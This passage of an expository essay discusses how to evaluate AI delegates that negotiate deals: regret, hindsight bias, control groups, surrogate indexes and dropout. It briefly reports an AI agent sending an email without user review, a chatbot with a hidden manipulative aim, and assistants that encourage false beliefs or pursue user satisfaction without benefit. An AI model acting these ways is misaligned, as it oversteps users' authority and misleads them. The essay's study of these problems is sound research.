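People can also regret what a delegate did even when they have no complaint about the result. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this *delegation regret* in *Assistant or Actor?*. They watched 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send emails, for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5 on several questions.

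| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 raised this as a concern, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have waited for a review. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

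The stakes alone don't explain the pattern. Pochampally and colleagues considered the submission check the most consequential task, but students could look at the agent's answer before acting on it. They couldn't take back an email once a professor had received it. Accepting a deal is much more like sending an email than checking a file, because it commits the principal to something in front of another person.

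The study is better at identifying this kind of regret than at measuring how common it is. The students were asked about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invites complaints. They all did the tasks in the same order with the same agent. The email also got the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have been about its quality. Nobody had a chance to undo anything, so the study recorded the students' concerns but not whether they would have acted on them.

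A fall in satisfaction doesn't always mean that the deal was bad. Suppose a delegate buys a desk for $75 while its principal is still deciding whether to move house. The price is excellent, but the principal may be furious that the delegate didn't ask first. *Choose Your Agent* found a similar preference for control, but its participants were choosing an assistant for next time, not judging something an agent had already done. A researcher can separate the two complaints by asking both "Knowing what you know now, would you accept this deal?" and "Should the agent have asked you first?" A benchmark price helps to check only the first answer.

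### Hindsight bias

A second rating may be better informed than the first but still unfair. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once the outcome is known. A buyer who hears that the seller would have taken $60 may decide that this was obvious from the start and that any competent delegate would have seen it. Unlike outcome bias, hindsight bias distorts people's idea of what the decision-maker could have known.

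Disclosure can also change how people remember their earlier views. If buyers are asked after disclosure how satisfied they were at first, some may say that they had doubts all along. Researchers therefore need to record the first rating before revealing anything. Salvi and colleagues asked their question about bias before the debriefing, and 22% said they had noticed it. If they had asked afterwards, many more might have said so.

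A researcher could measure the bias directly by asking buyers before disclosure how likely it is that the seller would have accepted less than $75. After disclosure, the buyers would try to recall their answer and receive a small payment if they got it right. If they first said 20% and now remember saying 50%, their judgment of the delegate has probably shifted in the same way. The researcher could then show them their original answer and the negotiation log before asking for the second rating.

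### A control group that learns nothing

Ratings can change between the first and second question for reasons unrelated to the disclosure. People have had longer to think, or they may guess that the researcher expects a change. In *RLHS*, the hindsight-trained chatbot's average rating hardly moved (from 3.69 to 3.71), which suggests that asking twice does not lower ratings by itself. But that chatbot's buyers also received information between the two ratings, and increases among some buyers may have offset decreases among others. Salvi and colleagues debriefed all five groups, so even the search condition doesn't show how many people would have switched without any new information.

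Random assignment to three groups would solve this. The ratings below are invented to show the calculation.

| Group | First rating | Told about the seller's $60 limit? | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked twice, told nothing | 6.0 | No | 5.8 |
| Asked twice, told in between | 6.0 | Yes | 4.4 |
| Told first, asked once | none | Yes | 3.6 |

The final rating fell from 6 to 4.4 after the disclosure. It would have fallen to 5.8 without the disclosure, which therefore lowered it by 1.4 points. People who had already given a 6 ended up 0.8 points higher than those who had given no earlier rating, which shows how strongly a first answer can limit the change in a second.

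Each group should include principals with good delegates and principals with bad ones, because learning the seller's limit lowered ratings of even good deals in the coin experiments. The disclosure is useful if it lowers ratings more for delegates that overpaid than for those that didn't.

The same applies to warnings about an AI system's motives. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some participants saw warnings during the conversation that pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of people who saw no warnings, and they rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable. These warnings seem to have worked much better than the labels on sponsored books, although the two studies measured different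 things. But every participant had a manipulative adviser, so more suspicion was always the right response. Only a study that also included honest advisers could show whether such warnings help people tell the two kinds apart.

### Timing and incentives

The best time for a second rating depends on what the researcher wants to know. Asking straight after disclosure leaves little time for other events to affect the answer, but people are angriest then. A further rating a week later would show whether the anger lasts. For a purchase, the delay would also give the buyer time to use the product, although the price of comparable goods may have changed by then.

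When a study lets people reverse a choice, it should give them a reason to take both decisions seriously. Salvi and colleagues based the bonus, a book, only on the choice participants made after the debriefing. Participants expected to receive the book, and the researchers learned only after collecting the data that they would have to pay its retail price instead, so the change did not affect anyone's decision. Paying out one of the two choices at random would make the earlier one count as well.

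A researcher could give each principal $100 to spend on a desk, let an AI delegate buy it, and ask the principal to rate the delegate. The researcher would then reveal what a second delegate paid the same seller, say $75 rather than $90, ask for another rating, and let the principal choose between the two delegates for a second purchase with real money. If principals had first rated the two delegates equally but then abandoned the one that paid $90, they probably lacked information when they gave the first rating. If they kept it, they might value something else about it, and asking them why would be more useful than collecting a third rating.

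## Following deals over time

Some of a delegate's failings appear only some time after the deal is made. Suppose an AI agent rents a flat for its user at $1,450 a month when similar flats cost $1,500, and the user rates the agent 7 out of 7. Ten months later, the user discovers that the lease lets the landlord raise the rent by any amount on renewal. The deal would have looked good in a comparison of rents at signing.

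Following a tenant over time shows how the year went under the lease they signed, but nobody sees how it would have gone under a different one. Researchers can't observe that alternative for any one tenant, but they can compare groups of tenants who had different delegates and were otherwise alike. How much researchers can learn about a delegate from a follow-up study depends mostly on whether it includes such a comparison.

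### Job offers a year later

The best evidence that early satisfaction is informative comes from people who negotiated their own job offers. *Getting Off on the Right Foot* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff, 2009) measured the economic value people gained in the negotiation and their subjective value, meaning how they felt about it. A year later, people with higher subjective value were more satisfied with their pay and jobs, and less inclined to leave. The economic outcomes had no apparent effect on any of these.

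A researcher who had recorded only the terms of the offers would have missed this result. It may have arisen because a job negotiation gives the candidate a first experience of the employer. A candidate who felt that the company listened and dealt fairly may have learned something true about what working there would be like. The salary is weaker evidence of that, and people may get used to it.

However, the study was small. *Job Offer Negotiations*, a review of this research by Chapman, Corner and Miles, reports that the study's sample was 70 business and MBA students. In a sample that size, a true correlation of 0.2 between salary and later job satisfaction would reach statistical significance less than 40% of the time, so the result is compatible with money having a modest effect.

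All three outcomes were also people's own reports. A cheerful person may feel good about a negotiation one year and a job the next, even if the two are unrelated. People who intend to leave a job also don't always do so. And because the negotiations weren't randomly assigned, people who felt well treated may have had offers from better employers. In that case, satisfaction with the negotiation could still be a useful predictor, but making candidates feel better wouldn't improve their jobs.

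*The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) later addressed the reliance on self-reports by having people negotiate twice. The second-round results didn't depend on anyone's mood when filling in a questionnaire. People with higher subjective value after the first round did better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart, even after the researchers controlled for the first round's economic results. They were also keener to negotiate with the same counterpart again, which the objective results did not predict. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the feelings, so some other quality, such as being easy to work with, could have produced both the good feelings and the good second deal.

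In both studies, people negotiated for themselves. A candidate whose AI delegate handles the offer by email never finds out whether the recruiter was patient or rude, so the candidate's satisfaction may lack the part that predicted the later outcomes. The result also seems more relevant to leases and building work, where the two sides have to keep dealing with each other, than to the sale of a used desk.

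Chapman and colleagues found only 24 empirical studies from 1965 to 2015 that dealt specifically with negotiating job offers or pay. One other longitudinal survey, of 33 business and MBA students, linked fair treatment during recruitment to the intention to stay. Researchers could learn much more by randomly assigning candidates to different AI delegates, then checking employment records a year later to see who had left.

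### Teachers whom students could not choose

The US Air Force Academy has run something close to that experiment with teachers. Carrell and West's *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010) uses records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to sections of about 20 in its compulsory courses. Everyone taking introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam. Each professor grades one question for all students, so a lenient professor can't give their own class an advantage.

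Calculus is a prerequisite for later required courses in mathematics, physics and engineering, so Carrell and West could measure a calculus professor's effect both on calculus marks and on marks in the later courses, which other people taught.

Random assignment makes it fair to credit the later marks to the calculus professor. At most universities, ambitious students might seek out a demanding professor, and they would do well in engineering no matter who taught them calculus. At the academy, each professor gets a similar mix of students, apart from chance differences. If one professor's former students keep doing better than another's by more than chance would explain, the professor must have made the difference.

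Carrell and West checked this in two ways. They found that students' earlier academic scores were spread across sections about as evenly as a lottery would spread them. They also tested whether the professors students had in later courses predicted the calculus marks those students had already received. They did not, as should be the case, since later teaching can't change earlier marks. A study of AI delegates could use the same check, because which delegate a principal gets today shouldn't predict how last year's purchases went.

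Calculus professors differed in how much they raised marks in calculus and in later courses. On either measure, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by about 5% of a standard deviation, but different professors did well on each. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in calculus and better in later courses. Carrell and West then compared three rankings of the calculus professors.

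| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student ratings and effect on calculus marks | 0.36 |
| Student ratings and effect on later marks | −0.31 |
| Effect on calculus marks and effect on later marks | −0.68 |

The professor who ranked last for later marks was sixth best in student ratings. Carrell and West can only speculate about the reasons. Less experienced professors may stick closely to the exam, which all the professors see in advance, while experienced ones teach a broader understanding. Students with a poor calculus mark may also work harder afterwards to make up for it.

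The estimation method probably exaggerates the negative correlations. Sections differ for reasons other than the professor, and the model assumes these differences affect calculus marks and later marks almost identically. If a section does well in calculus but only averagely later, the model attributes the gap to the professor, as a positive effect on calculus marks and a negative effect on later ones, so the two estimates tend to move in opposite directions. A rough calculation from the published variances, assuming three sections per professor, gives a correlation of about −0.5 between the estimates even if the true effects are unrelated. The model's direct estimate of the correlation between the true effects is only about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

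The same problem affects the −0.31, since anything correlated with a high estimate for calculus will tend to be correlated with a low one for later courses. It is safer to conclude that ratings did not show which professors helped students most in the long run than that they showed which ones did harm. In the 2008 version of the paper, which compared ratings and results across all subjects, Carrell and West also called ratings poor predictors of later achievement.

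Even this weaker result matters for AI delegates. After a whole term with their professors, students could judge quite well how much the teaching helped with the next exam, but not how much it would help two years later. A tenant signing a lease can likewise see the rent but not how the renewal clause will work out. A researcher could randomly assign an AI delegate to each of several hundred tenants, collect the tenants' ratings at signing, and compare them with the total each tenant had paid after two years.

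### Regret in conversation logs

Companies that run AI assistants already have millions of conversations in which people ask for help and sometimes come back to say how it went. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for conversations that could leave people worse off in one of three ways:

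- **Beliefs:** the assistant encourages a false picture of reality, for example by confirming that a user's colleagues are plotting against them.
- **Value judgments:** the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Actions:** the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a former partner.

The third is closest to delegation. Users asked for complete messages, sent them as written, and returned for more. Most of these cases concerned personal relationships, but careers and money also came up often.

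One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common kind of severe case, which concerned beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

Sharma and colleagues distinguished a conversation's potential for harm from signs that the harm had occurred. For actions, the main sign was regret. Users who had sent messages written by the assistant came back and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Such signs appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. For beliefs, the sign was that the user had adopted the false belief or acted on it, which appeared in 0.048% of conversations.

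To see whether users approved of these conversations, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The table compares the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Moderate or severe potential for harm | Signs that harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | Above average | Above average |
| **Value judgments** | Above average | Well below average |
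| **Actions** | Above average | Well below average |

People seem to like being told what to do until it goes wrong. When the harm is a false belief, they may still like being told what to do, because believing something false feels the same as being right. Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

The low ratings for actions are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers identified these cases largely by finding users who said they regretted what they had done, and such users tend to click thumbs down. The comparison doesn't show what share of those who followed the assistant's advice came to regret it, or how those people had felt before they sent the message.

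The high ratings for potentially harmful conversations don't depend on anyone expressing regret, but they have other possible explanations. Someone who gets help with a painful break-up may give a high rating out of gratitude for the attention, despite the script. Sharma and colleagues point out that they don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply. Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical.

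Conversation logs also end before the outcome is known. If a tenant copies out an AI-written demand for lower rent and the landlord responds by not renewing the lease, the log contains only the demand and perhaps a "perfect, thanks". The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so a complaint in a new conversation the next day would not count as a sign of regret about the first. They therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. An AI company could learn more by asking a random sample of users, a month later, whether they sent the message and whether they would send it again. The sample should include people whose conversations raised no concern, since some of them will have regrets too.

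### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Following deals for a year is expensive, and by then the developer may have replaced the delegate. When a treatment takes years to show its effect, medical researchers look for a *surrogate*, an early measure that can stand in for the later outcome. Satisfaction at signing could be a surrogate for how a deal turns out if it meets a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989.

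Let A be the delegate, S the early measure, Y the later outcome, and X what the researcher knew about the principal beforehand. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets it out, the condition is

A ⊥ Y | S, X

which means that A and Y are independent once S and X are known. For two similar tenants who both gave a 6, knowing which delegate each of them had should be no help in predicting how their leases worked out. This has the same form as Holmström's condition for an uninformative signal. If it holds, waiting for the later outcome tells the researcher nothing more about the delegate than the early rating did.

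It isn't enough for satisfied people to do better later. Suppose delegates A and B each buy desks for 100 people, who say on delivery whether they are satisfied. A year later, a researcher works out how much more each desk was worth to its owner than it cost.

| | Delegate A | Delegate B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied buyers | 50 | 80 |
| Average later value, satisfied buyers | $36 | $20 |
| Average later value, dissatisfied buyers | $12 | $10 |
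| Average later value, all buyers | $24 | $18 |

With either delegate, satisfied buyers got more from their desks than dissatisfied buyers did. Delegate B satisfied more buyers, but its buyers were $6 worse off on average. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. It arises here because B describes every desk as a find, so its satisfied buyers are less likely to have a good desk than the other delegate's satisfied buyers. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots, whose ratings did not match their usefulness, may have differed in a similar way.

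*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways for the condition to fail. First, the delegate may affect the later outcome in a way that the early measure doesn't capture, such as through a renewal clause that the tenant hasn't noticed. Second, something unobserved may affect both the early measure and the later outcome. For example, easygoing people may give higher ratings and also put up with a wobbly desk for longer. Satisfaction would then correlate with later value in past data partly because of temperament, and a delegate that raised satisfaction by being charming would get credit for later value that its charm didn't produce.

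### Combining several early measures

The more early measures a researcher has, the less likely it is that a delegate's effect bypasses all of them. Susan Athey and other economists therefore proposed combining them into a *surrogate index*. The researcher first uses past deals, whose later outcomes are known, to predict the outcome from the early measures:

index = E[Y | S, X]

The researcher then runs a new experiment, calculates the index for each principal, and compares the averages between delegates without waiting for the outcomes. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* lists three assumptions this comparison requires. The new experiment must assign delegates at random, or at least without hidden differences between the groups. The early measures together must satisfy Prentice's condition. The relationship between the early measures and the outcome must be the same in the new deals as in the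 past ones.

The desk example shows how an index with too few measures can rank delegates wrongly. If the researcher knows the outcomes only for delegate A's buyers, an index based on satisfaction alone predicts 0.8 × $36 + 0.2 × $12, or $31.20, for delegate B. The true figure is $18, so B appears $7.20 better than A when it is $6 worse.

Suppose a sturdy desk is worth $40 to its buyer in the long run and a wobbly one is worth nothing, and that A bought 60 sturdy desks and B bought 45. If someone checks each desk on delivery, an index based on sturdiness correctly predicts $24 for A and $18 for B. Adding satisfaction to the index would not improve its predictions, because sturdiness alone determines the later value.

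For a lease, the early measures could include the rent relative to the market, the renewal and repair clauses, any misreports in the negotiation log, and the tenant's rating before and after disclosure. The past data would show how much weight each deserves.

Companies have tested such indexes on their own customers, with fairly good results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) re-examined 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test groups. Conclusions based on an index from the first 14 days agreed with those based on the effects measured at day 63 about 95% of the time. But the index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched on the basis of the later effects. Much of the overall agreement may come from changes that had no clear effect at either time.

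*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covered a longer period. The researchers used an index based on early data to estimate how a treatment affected a firm's revenue from its customers over 18 months. After the first month, these estimates were indistinguishable from those based on the actual 18-month revenue. When the researchers instead chose whom to treat based directly on revenue from the first one to six months, they did not detectably improve on what the firm was already doing.

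Both tests predicted a behaviour or a payment from earlier figures closely related to it. The Netflix index used early readings of the same outcome it was meant to predict. Satisfaction is less closely related to how a lease works out, so the link between them is likely to be looser. It is also easier to break, because delegates trained to score well on an index that includes satisfaction may learn to please people in ways that have no later benefit. Past deals would then no longer be a good guide to new ones, so a developer would need to keep following some deals to the end and updating the index.

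### People who drop out

Longer studies lose more people, and the losses are rarely random. In the example below, 100 tenants use each delegate. After a year, 90% of contented tenants answer the survey but only 30% of the others do, perhaps because they have stopped using the service.

| | Delegate A | Delegate B |
|---|---|---|
| Contented tenants | 80 | 60 |
| Contented tenants who reply | 72 | 54 |
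| Other tenants who reply | 6 | 12 |
| Share of replies from contented tenants | 92% | 82% |

Both delegates look better than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 10. The researcher can find the range for each delegate by assuming first that everyone who didn't reply was discontented, and then that they were all contented. The true share of contented people is between 72% and 94% for A and between 54% and 88% for B. These ranges overlap so much that B might be the better delegate. Paying people to reply would narrow the ranges.

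A better solution is to use records that don't depend on anyone's willingness to answer, such as rent payments, returned goods or court claims. At the Air Force Academy, students who had struggled with calculus still had to take the later courses, so those whom bad teaching had put off the subject still appeared in the course records. Some students left the academy, but Carrell and West found no sign that this depended on their calculus professors' rank, experience or qualifications.

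### How long to wait

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice in online experiments, defines a short-run effect as the effect after seven days or the length of a typical experiment, but leaves the long run to depend on context. For deals, a suitable follow-up period can often be based on the contract. A year covers a lease until renewal, while a month may be enough for a phone bill, because a promised discount should appear on the next statement.

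Following a deal for longer captures more of the delegate's effect, but it also gives unrelated events more time to affect the outcome. Suppose one delegate's leases save tenants $200 a year more than another's, and tenants' annual costs vary with a standard deviation of $1,000 because of job changes, repairs and other events. A researcher would need about 390 tenants per delegate to detect the difference 80% of the time. If the standard deviation grew to $2,000 in the second year and the difference stayed the same, the study would need four times as many tenants.

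A surrogate index can also help here. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* notes that, when the surrogacy assumption holds, an index gives more precise estimates because it leaves out irrelevant variation in the later outcome. If an index of lease terms captured the whole $200 and varied by only $300 between tenants, about 35 tenants per delegate would be enough.

Researchers should choose the date of the main comparison before they see any results. Otherwise, they could report whichever month favoured their own delegate. They can still collect ratings at several points, such as at signing, after the first repair request and at renewal, to find out when tenants begin to notice the difference.

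### Events that have nothing to do with the delegate

Random assignment spreads unrelated events evenly across delegates on average, but only if the delegates work at the same time. If a company replaces one delegate with another in June and rents rise in July, tenants represented by the new delegate will have worse deals even if it negotiates as well as the old one. Running both delegates side by side for a few months avoids this.

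Individual tenants have no comparison group. A tenant whose building is sold after three months may blame the delegate, and another may praise it because a new train station opened nearby. Later ratings can therefore contain more outcome bias than early ones, even though they draw on more experience. Asking tenants separately about the terms of the lease and about their year in the flat would help reduce this bias.

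It isn't always obvious which events are unrelated, though. A new boiler failing in January is bad luck, but if the inspection report had called the boiler unsafe, a careful delegate would have asked for a repair clause. Researchers can save the listing, lease and inspection report at signing, and have someone note which risks a careful delegate should have dealt with. That person should do this before anyone knows which risks came true.
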